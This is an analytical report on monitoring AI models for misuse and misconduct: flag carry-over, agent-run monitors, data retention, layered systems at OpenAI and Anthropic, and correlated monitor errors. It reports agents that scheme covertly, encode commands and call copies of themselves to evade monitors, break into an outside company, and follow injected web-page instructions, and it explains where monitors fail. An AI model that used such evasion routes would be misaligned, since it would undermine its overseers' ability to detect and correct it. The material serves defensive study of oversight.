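The break-even point is a flag rate of about 6.9%. Under the "m-strike" rules used in network security, an operator acts after a fixed number of signals. These rules have no such correction unless the operator also limits the period or volume over which strikes count.

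Correcting for volume doesn't make a weak check informative. Selecting users with at least eight flags in 60 conversations would pick out 19% of the bad users and 1% of the harmless ones, but harmless users are so much more common that they would still make up about 70% of those selected. A bad user would need roughly 300 conversations, about 15 of them misuse, before the first check's results reached a combined ratio of 100. Confirmed flags provide strong evidence much sooner, since the first one comes after about 23 conversations on average and has a ratio of 86 by itself.

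### From one exchange to the next

A warning carries further within a conversation, because people tend to stay on a subject. Suppose the exchange after a harmful one is also harmful 60% of the time. The table shows how the effect of one flag from the first check fades over later exchanges. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the next result must reach before the operator should refuse an exchange, if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

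| What the operator checks next | Probability of harm | Ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged exchange, with an independent check | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| The next exchange in the same conversation | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| The user's next conversation | 0.18% | 27 |
| Someone else's exchange | 0.1% | 50 |

An operator who applied the 2.8 to everything the user did for the next month would be using a standard about ten times too lax.

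Shared context also produces repeated false alarms. A malware sample that stays in an agent's context can trigger flags throughout the run, and a hospital administrator who asks about ransomware will probably mention it again in the next message. The operator can reasonably stay suspicious for the rest of a conversation while treating several flags on the same material as little more evidence than one.

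### Harm in the sequence of an agent's steps

The steps of an agent run serve one task, so a warning about one step should count heavily in judging the others. But it may be that no single step deserves a warning. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests *predictive monitoring*, which means judging from the early steps of a run whether it will end in a harmful act. It uses 1,000 short runs in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In one, a university admissions agent publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which faculty. Each step looks proper, but through them the agent is preparing to preselect candidates tied to particular faculty members.

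The language model GPT-5-mini wrote the runs in pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, but in one the agent also pursues a hidden objective. Before showing the runs to the monitor, the researchers replaced phrases that gave the objective away, such as "frame as", and cut each harmful run just before its first openly unethical step.

The table gives F1 scores:

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
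| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175–0.261 |

A monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667 on a test set that is half harmful. The smallest general-purpose model tested scored exactly that in all five domains. GPT-4o scored lower, and the Qwen3Guard models, trained specifically to recognise unsafe content, scored far lower because they check for overt harm, which these runs do not contain.

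The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped annotators whose F1 fell below 0.3, and the remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The score still suggests that the early steps contain usable evidence.

The models became more accurate as they saw more of the run. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering generally lowered their F1. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind their misses and most often found that the models had judged steps one at a time or trusted a procedure because it looked official. An operator who checks steps separately builds the first fault into the system.

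*PreAct-Bench* also recalculates its results assuming that 8% of runs are harmful. Gemma3-27B then misses 14% of harmful runs, but only 35% of its flags are correct. GPT-5.4 raises no false alarms but misses 31% of harmful runs. No model meets the paper's lenient standard of missing at most 25% of harmful runs with at least 70% of flags correct. The 8% is a guess based on how often people send chatbots malicious requests, and harmful agent runs may be much rarer. At the invented service's rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of Gemma's flags would be correct. The runs are also synthetic and only five to ten steps long, so they provide little evidence about runs with hundreds of steps.

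If a run goes wrong, the operator needs to know where, because that determines which steps the warning should affect. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the first faulty step. They took about 34,000 sound runs, inserted a fault into a copy of each, and had a language model continue from there, which produced about 32,000 usable faulty runs. The faults included wrong actions, bad reasoning, pointless loops, and failures to stop when a task was finished or impossible.

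Without special training, models of similar size detected many of the faulty runs but correctly located the fault in fewer than 10% of cases. Training raised the F1 score for detection from 70% to 82% and the rate of correct location from 6% to 54%. The researchers counted a location as correct only if the model also described the faulty content, because in early trials models often named the right step without finding what was wrong with it.

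The ability to locate faults transferred less well than the ability to detect them. A version trained without tasks in simulated physical environments detected faults there about as well as the fully trained one (83% against 84%), but located only 38% of them instead of 53%. The faults were mistakes and waste without ill intent, and an attacker's steps may look much less like errors, so the figures show only that a specialised model can learn to assess a run as a whole.

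Locating the first bad step is useful even at 54%. If a monitor finds that step 12 was the first to go wrong, the agent can return to step 11 and try again, and the monitor can stop suspecting steps 1 to 11. But some harm has no such starting point. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) generated runs in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own. The bad behaviour usually occurred in a few tool calls in one of their two synthetic datasets, but was more often spread over many steps in the other. Their monitors therefore read the whole run and give it a single score.

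Reading whole runs removes most of the need for carry-over rules, but it requires much more reading. A monitor that rereads a 100-step run from the beginning after every step reads 5,050 steps. Rereading every ten steps reduces this to 550, but a harmful act can then go unnoticed for up to nine steps. Between full readings, the monitor can run a check that uses less compute on each step, and start the next full reading early if that check raises a flag. An operator with enough labelled runs could also learn how much evidence a whole sequence of scores provides, as E-valuator does to detect failed runs.

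### Linking a user's conversations

Some misuse is visible only across conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who submits hundreds of slightly reworded versions of the same prompt, hoping that one gets through. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers can look across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

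A company has to keep requests to link them, but many business customers have had zero-retention agreements. Under these agreements, automated checks examine each request separately, and the company then discards the text. Anthropic does keep the results of its safety classifiers, so a flag can remain after the conversation that caused it is deleted. The company can then count a user's flags but can no longer find out whether four of them came from four suspicious requests or from one harmless document that the user pasted in repeatedly.

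In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, including from customers with zero-retention agreements. By default, its staff cannot read the text, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The company logs each access. It deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

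A 30-day window helps more when the checks are better. With the first check alone, a bad user in the running example would have to hold about ten conversations a day for the evidence to reach a ratio of 100 within the window. With confirmed flags, one conversation a day would usually produce a ratio of 86. Better checks therefore let an operator keep less private text.

Many customers in regulated industries found the retention rule hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 of them, Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026. The process has four steps:

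1. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs of stolen credentials.
3. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses.
4. The customer's security team looks up the flagged conversations and, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports back to Anthropic.

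Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that a human reviewer is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but that many customers need the reviewer to be on their own staff. This is because some of the text is privileged legal material or confidential financial information that outsiders may not see.

In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system automatically reviews activity across related interactions and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide on enforcement, and the customer can appeal by choosing to share the relevant text.

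The two companies thus avoid much of the conflict between linking requests and keeping them private, but each arrangement has a weakness. OpenAI may have to act on a category and a severity without knowing what the user wrote. Anthropic relies on the customer to investigate, which should work well for a rogue employee or a stolen password, but much less well if the people running the customer's business are misusing the model. Neither company has published figures on how often these systems are right.

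### When an account is not one person

The calculations so far assume that each account belongs to one person. Suppose 100 equally active employees share an account and one of them misuses the model in 5% of conversations. Only 0.05% of the account's conversations are then misuse. For the account as a whole, a flag from the first check has a ratio of 1.01, which is almost no evidence, and a flag from both checks has a ratio of 1.85. Tightening checks on the whole account would burden 99 innocent people for very little gain. The operator should attach the flag to a narrower unit if possible, such as one employee's login or one access key.

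Security researchers present a different problem, because their harmless work looks like misuse. Suppose again that the first check flags half of a researcher's harmless conversations. If a researcher misused the model 5% of the time, the check would flag 52% of their conversations, so one flag has a ratio of 1.04. Thirty flags in 60 conversations would be no evidence either way. An operator who used the general rates would instead calculate a ratio of about 26 million and conclude that the researcher was almost certainly misusing the model. Correcting for volume would not prevent this error. The operator has to compare the researcher with other people who do similar work, and should rely on checks that can distinguish defensive work from attacks.

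A flag can also correctly identify harmful conduct but attribute it to the wrong person. An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page may try to steal data while working for an innocent user. That warning should carry over to the rest of the run and to other runs that read the same page, but it is very little evidence about the user, who may be the victim. Similarly, when credentials are stolen, the operator has good reason to restrict the account immediately, but the thief's conduct should not count against the owner once the owner has regained control and changed the credentials.

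Conversely, one person may control many accounts. Four flags in ten conversations have a ratio of about 9 when they come from one account. If the same conversations are spread over ten accounts, no account has a ratio above 1.85, and the operator can combine the evidence only if it knows that the accounts belong together. A mistaken link adds a stranger's flags to an innocent person's record, so the operator should treat links as uncertain evidence and give weakly linked flags less weight. Storing a customer's data separately could also make it harder to link its accounts to those at other companies.

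People who intend harm may adapt to any carry-over rule they learn about, so a clean history is weaker evidence than the calculations imply. Operators should keep checking individual exchanges regardless of the user's record.

### Privacy and unequal treatment

An operator that checks each exchange separately can delete it afterwards. Carry-over requires a record of what each person has asked over weeks, and nearly everyone in that record is harmless. The exception for flagged text makes this worse, because if a flag from the first check in the running example were enough to extend retention, 98% of the text kept for longer would be harmless. People may also avoid legitimate questions about drugs, extremism or their own health if they expect the questions to be held against them later.

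Customer-held keys and automated review partly address this objection, since they greatly reduce what the AI company's staff can read. They protect individual employees less, because under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the person who opens a flagged conversation works for the user's own employer. Many people would rather have a stranger read their questions than a colleague. Businesses already monitor staff for insider threats, so this kind of intrusion isn't new, but "zero data retention" protects the company that signs the agreement more than the people who type the prompts. Members of the public don't get that protection, because Anthropic's consumer plans already retain conversations and its new system is for eligible organisations.

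Unequal treatment is harder to fix, because adding up flags magnifies small differences in error rates. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 5% of most people's conversations but 10% of those in a particular dialect or profession. The second group is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in a single conversation, but about twelve times as likely to be wrongly flagged at least four times in ten conversations (1.3% against 0.1%). A disparity that seems tolerable when conversations are tested separately can therefore become severe once flags carry over. The closer checking that follows then produces more flags by itself.

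Ignoring a user's history also disadvantages harmless people. An operator who cannot tell a persistent attacker from a curious student has to apply the same flagging threshold to both, and may set it lower for everyone. Carrying warnings over from earlier outputs could in principle leave most people with less scrutiny. This justifies the practice only if the operator measures false positive rates for different groups of users and adjusts the weight of a flag accordingly, which may require collecting sensitive information about them.

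Vetting partly solves this problem, because a security researcher who proves their occupation can have their flags judged against those of other researchers. Proving this is easiest for someone whose employer can vouch for them, so independent researchers and students would still face the general rule. They need a way to contest a flag and have it removed from their record. Whoever decides the appeal needs to see the conversation that caused the flag, which the user may have to supply if the operator has deleted it.

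## Layered monitoring at AI companies

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a monitoring system in daily use. OpenAI's covers AI agents working inside the company, where the main concern is unauthorised actions. It starts with probes and uses checks that need more computing as suspicion grows. Anthropic's looks for misuse in customers' conversations. The model that has just answered a user also assesses the conversation, which takes so little extra computing that the company can do it after every response.

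### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI numbers its automated layers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come last, with the aim of intervening before an incident gets worse.

Later layers of this kind can find evidence that the first check did not have. Suppose an agent copies a set of passwords and a probe flags the action. A language model reading the agent's commands could detect that the passwords went to another server inside the company. An investigating agent could then look for the request that prompted the copying, and might find that an engineer had asked for the passwords to be moved. A second reading of the commands could not have uncovered that request. An operator who can get such evidence has less need to lower the threshold after a flag.

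### Tests on past incidents

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors.

Recorded incidents alone would be an incomplete test because they include only those that somebody found, and the ones nobody found may be harder to detect. A detection rate also doesn't show how many false alarms responders must handle.

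A group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unauthorised message board that had appeared among the agents before the break-in. If a monitor had flagged it and the operator had extended the flag to every agent using the board, closer checks could have begun before the attack.

Even an early alert may come too late if nothing is done until a person reads it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists two defences besides monitoring: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and safeguards that block actions.

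### The cost of investigating

Responders often can't read all the evidence themselves. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to Hall and Thompson, its investigators had AI agents do much of the reading and spent about $400,000 on the analysis, roughly $300 per transcript. A company can afford that after a serious incident, but not after every flag from a probe.

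Giving a monitor more time and context does not guarantee a better verdict. METR warned that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Longer transcripts could make this worse if they contain more of the agent's excuses.

When Hall and Thompson tested models as auditors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the logs. A different prompt might have fixed this, but a monitoring system still needs a rule for refusals. If it records a refusal as "no problem found", the most alarming transcripts could be the ones that escape review. It would be safer to send transcripts that a model refuses to classify to another model or a person.

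### The change since March

The layered design differs considerably from the one OpenAI described in March 2026, when the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to review 99.9% of its internal coding traffic after the fact. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 steps in that time. OpenAI also used other monitors, including older models, on each run.

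The March monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour they had not reported. For example, it found agents encoding commands to get around monitors and calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions. Employee reports are an easy test, though, because an agent trying to avoid a monitor would probably also try to avoid being noticed by employees.

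In March, nearly every run got the expensive check. If the October reviewer receives only the runs that the probes flag, it will never receive the harmful runs they miss. On the invented service, the same change lowers the number of harmful exchanges caught from 950 to 855. OpenAI's probes may miss much less than the first check in that example. The savings could also fund deeper investigation of flagged cases, which the March design left largely to people.

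*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in the version of those systems that OpenAI was using on July 21. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This coverage matters more than any threshold, because later layers cannot catch activity that never reaches the first. Anthropic has also had a gap in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large amount of traffic for which the relevant classifiers were not running.

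### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic calls its new method self-assessment. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking about the safety of the conversation. Claude's reply covers five things:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
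- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, along with a long set of rules. Claude has already processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory, so it only needs to read the new instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computing at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers.

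Self-assessment takes so little computation that the operator does not need a weaker check to decide which conversations need a stronger one. It can replace the first check in a cascade and still use the model's full ability. In a test of four model sizes described in the same report, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. A company that relied on self-assessment alone would therefore have its weakest monitoring on its smallest models, although those models are also less useful to most attackers.

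Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. Claude first learned to imitate assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had the full safety rules. Anthropic then rewarded it for, among other things, identifying harm correctly, choosing the right category and giving a priority close to the stronger model's. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the detection rate for the missing category hardly fell. This suggests the method can find kinds of misuse that nobody has built a classifier for.

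Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, according to Zhang and colleagues. In one case reported by 凤凰网, a single business customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

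O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the main objection. A small moderation model may understand less, but the prompt that got Claude to help has not also influenced the moderator. If the prompt still influences Claude when it assesses the conversation, the answer and the assessment will both fail. A model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessment, so self-assessment is much better suited to catching misuse by people than misconduct by Claude, although it has recorded some unauthorised actions by Claude.

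### Agreement with another classifier

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the classifier rates as high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. These published detection rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier. They are easy to mistake for sensitivity, which also depends on the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses.

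Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those. Its sensitivity then depends on how it does with the other 20%:

| Share of the classifier's misses that self-assessment flags | True sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 82% |

The first two rows seem more likely than the last two for most kinds of harm, because Claude learned the task from another model's assessments and may share that model's blind spots. But some misuse was found only through self-assessment, so the blind spots don't overlap completely.

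The classifier's false alarms also make the agreement rate harder to interpret. If the stronger check on the invented service were the reference, it would flag 10,940 exchanges, only 950 of them harmful. Another check could agree with 78% of those flags while missing every harmful exchange. A competent monitor is very unlikely to do this, but an agreement rate means little when most of the reference's flags are wrong. The 94% for high-priority conversations is more reassuring, since the classifier is probably right more often about those.

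The false positive rate has the same weakness if it also relies on the stronger classifier's labels. If self-assessment caught a harmful conversation that the classifier missed, that correct detection would count as a false positive and worsen the monitor's score.

Measuring a monitor's sensitivity requires knowing which cases are harmful without relying on the monitor. Hall and Thompson used logs that METR's human reviewers had labelled. Reviewers also miss things, but the labels for most examples of agents hiding their abilities did not depend on anyone spotting the misconduct. Researchers had produced those examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instructions from its written reasoning. OpenAI's simulated attacks have the same advantage, but neither kind of test can measure how often a monitor catches misconduct that nobody thought to simulate.

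### From flagged conversations to accounts

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block answers as they appear. When researchers tested it that way, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker can tell which request triggered the block and try another version. The company instead records the result without telling the user. Each night it groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff.

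Hiding flags from users denies attackers the feedback they need, but it also means a harmful answer has usually reached them long before anyone reviews it. This tradeoff seems reasonable for a scam that runs for weeks, but it would be a bad one for a single answer about a biological weapon, so Anthropic also needs classifiers that can stop a response.

The nightly rule is a form of carry-over, and it favours small accounts. Suppose self-assessment wrongly gives high priority to one harmless conversation in 10,000, and staff review any account with two or more such flags in a day.

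| Harmless conversations per day | Chance of a review that day |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 50,000 | 96% |

Large customers would be under review almost constantly unless the threshold rose with their traffic. An attacker who triggered one high-priority flag a day for a month would never meet the condition.

Claude assesses the whole conversation so far after every response. A user who asks one alarming question and then ten follow-up questions could therefore collect eleven flags for one event, unless the operator counts flagged conversations instead of individual flags.

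Claude makes each assessment without access to its earlier ones. A flag after the third response cannot itself make Claude more suspicious after the fourth, although the text that prompted the flag still can. This removes one way of counting the same evidence twice.

An operator can also use information about a customer to reduce suspicion. For example, an administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction saying that the user has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source program. Claude then accepts work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. When a security professional's harmless work keeps triggering flags, this exemption is better than a higher threshold for everything because it covers only the authorised target.

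### Which kind of escalation each system uses

All these systems call a stronger check after a flag, but they differ in how much suspicion it takes.

| System | First check | What leads to further review | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Language model on nearly all internal coding traffic | A severe case | Human reviewers |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Probes | A flag | Language model, then automated investigators and people |
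| Anthropic's self-assessment | The model that answered the user | Several high-priority flags on an account in one day | Safety staff |

Anthropic's nightly rule also adds up results before calling the stronger check, much as a sequential test does, but it subtracts nothing for harmless conversations. The company's probe cascade instead combines scores within a single exchange, so the first result counts towards the final verdict on that exchange.

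Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes another response, disabling a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. This changes what the user can do rather than how closely the company checks them. It limits harm even if every later check fails, but a mistaken flag takes away a feature an innocent user may need.

None of this establishes whether a flag also lowers a later threshold. The order of the layers in OpenAI's system doesn't show whether the reviewer applies the same threshold to a flagged run as to any other run, or a lower one. It also doesn't show how long a flag matters. A flag might affect only the activity that caused it, the rest of the run, or everything the agent does for a month. Similarly, a count of one day's flags doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff give extra weight to an account they investigated last week, or for how long.

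OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports help outsiders understand what can go wrong, but six selected cases can't show how often flags lead to investigations or how often those investigations find nothing.

Companies have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because an attacker who knew that two high-priority flags in a day would lead to a review could stop after the first. That reason applies much less to the share of reviewed accounts that turn out to be harmless. An attacker would learn little from that figure, and customers could use it to judge how likely a review is to be a mistake.

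## Correlated checks and reviewers who know about the first flag

A second check is worth running only if it adds evidence that the first one lacked. Most of the calculations for the invented service assume that it does, with the stronger check wrongly flagging 1% of harmless exchanges whether or not the first check flagged them. In practice, the second check may add less evidence, either because both checks react to the same features of the text or because the second reviewer knows what the first check found and leans towards it.

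### What correlation does to the totals

Two checks are conditionally dependent if, among harmless cases or among harmful ones, one result helps to predict the other. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers independence tenable only for tests based on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and testing for genetic material. For other pairs, it adds a covariance term to the product rule for serial testing:

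joint sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance among harmful cases

*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* makes the same correction for healthy people:

joint false positive rate = F₁ × F₂ + covariance among harmless cases

A positive covariance means that the checks flag the same cases more often than they would if they were independent. The covariance has a maximum because the number of cases flagged by both checks cannot exceed the number flagged by the check that flags fewer.

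On the invented service, the first check wrongly flags 5% of all harmless exchanges and the stronger check 1%. In the worst case, the first check also wrongly flags every harmless exchange that the stronger check would. The stronger check then flags 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%. The table shows this case and some milder ones, with the number of harmful exchanges caught held at 855.

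| Correlation among harmless exchanges | First check's false alarms that the stronger check also flags | False alarms after both checks | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 500 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 5% | about 2,670 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 12% | about 5,920 | 13% |
| 0.44 | 20% | 9,990 | 8% |

The highest correlation these two error rates allow is only 0.44, and even 0.1 causes most of the loss in precision. At 0.44, the first check filters out none of the stronger check's false alarms. Running the stronger check on everything would produce the same 9,990 false alarms and catch 95 more harmful exchanges, so the first check's only benefit would be to save computation.

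Correlation also weakens the case for lowering the second threshold after a flag. With independent checks, lowering it was worthwhile only if a miss was at least 55 times as bad as a false alarm. If the checks are correlated and the same change raises the stronger check's false positive rate on flagged exchanges from 20% to 40%, it still catches 36 more harmful exchanges but adds 9,990 false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 278 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the change.

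Correlated misses, by contrast, let more harmful exchanges through, because both checks fail on the same ones. The first check misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and the stronger check misses 50. If the misses are independent, only five exchanges escape both checks. If the first check also misses all 50 that the stronger check misses, 50 escape both.

The serial rule looks better in that case, because the stronger check confirms all 900 of the harmful exchanges that the first check flagged, instead of 855. But it could find only 50 of the 100 that the first check cleared, instead of 95. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, positive dependence generally raises the second test's sensitivity among people who tested positive on the first test and lowers it among those who tested negative. An operator who measured the stronger check's sensitivity only on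 flagged exchanges would get 100%. If the operator used that check to audit cleared exchanges, they would estimate the first check's sensitivity at 95%, when it is 90%.

### Shared errors among AI models

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. An operator who upgrades two model-based checks may therefore get fewer errors in total, but the checks may share a larger proportion of them.

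*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A monitor usually has only two answers to choose from, so what matters is how often two monitors are wrong on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

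effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

The panel of nine judges is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and people differ on many of the items. But Kohli also found that the panel was worth about two independent votes when the models had to pick the better of two responses.

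*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the others, but the paper gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of paired monitors. Pairs of models judged the same claims, and the experiment measured how often both accepted a false one, which corresponds to two monitors clearing the same harmful exchange. When the judgments came from probes on the models' activations, both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The probes did better only because each was more accurate, since their errors were at least as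 correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

Choosing models from different families also helped less than expected. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Using models from two different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors differ, and an operator should measure the pair it plans to use.

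These results seem to conflict with those of Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. This may be because Gorbett and colleagues compared two probes with two text judges, while Anthropic's pair has one of each, and a mixed pair may well make more varied mistakes than either matched pair. Adding the probe to the classifier also stopped many more attacks, while adding a second external classifier brought only a modest gain. But the probe and the classifier learned from the same training exchanges, so both could miss a kind of misuse that those exchanges didn't include. Claude's self-assessment is at the other extreme, because it shares all its weights with the model it checks.

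Operators can find some shared errors without knowing which cases are harmful. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It cannot find the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An operator could similarly ask two monitors, in separate calls, whether an exchange is harmful and whether it is harmless.

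### Reviewers who know about the flag

Two checks with different blind spots can become dependent if the second reviewer learns the first result. Forensic scientists have studied this problem for two decades. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners received prints they had already judged, along with a story that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. DNA analysts also interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

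Hearing about an earlier verdict has a similar effect. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, examiners who heard that a previous match had been a mistake tended to abandon a match of their own. A review cited in the paper found this kind of bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

Knowing a DNA result can affect how an examiner reads a fingerprint, and witnesses who hear of a confession may change whom they pick from a line-up. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* explains that anyone who combines such evidence can end up counting the same information twice. If the examiner knew the DNA result, a court that treats the DNA and the fingerprint as separate confirmations gives the DNA more weight than it deserves.

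Even slight deference to the first flag makes a reviewer's confirmations much less reliable when most flags are false. Suppose a reviewer is as accurate as the stronger check but, when told about the flag, confirms one in ten of the cases they would otherwise clear. On the invented service, the reviewer then confirms about 4,945 more false alarms and between four and five more harmful exchanges. The predictive value falls from 63% to 14%, almost as low as if the two checks were strongly correlated.

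### Earlier verdicts and language models

Earlier scores can sway language models too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some calls, the prompt presented the text as a revision and listed an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower scores when the prompt included this earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

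The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one text, an earlier score of 3.9 affected GPT-4.1 about as much as a score of 1.0, though on another text the lower scores had more effect. A reviewer who reacts to a flag without considering how strong it was makes the same mistake as a rule that lowers the threshold by a fixed amount after every flag.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched 17 of them, or about 10%, to the wrong label it was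 shown. Each prompt with an earlier result also listed an attempt number and called the item a revision, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

An earlier verdict would still be useful if it made a model check more carefully. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models on 435 pieces of vulnerable code and 435 harmless counterparts. They told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or, in another test of the same code, "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a share of the real flaws that was 28 percentage points higher with the "VULNERABLE" label than with "SAFE", but its false positive rate was also 32 points higher. GPT-5.2 flagged less code with the "VULNERABLE" label.

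Shahriar and colleagues also varied the author's reputation and the wording of the task. Across all these changes, sensitivity and the false positive rate moved by almost equal amounts. The extra flags therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they were as uninformative as those from the loose setting in the running example.

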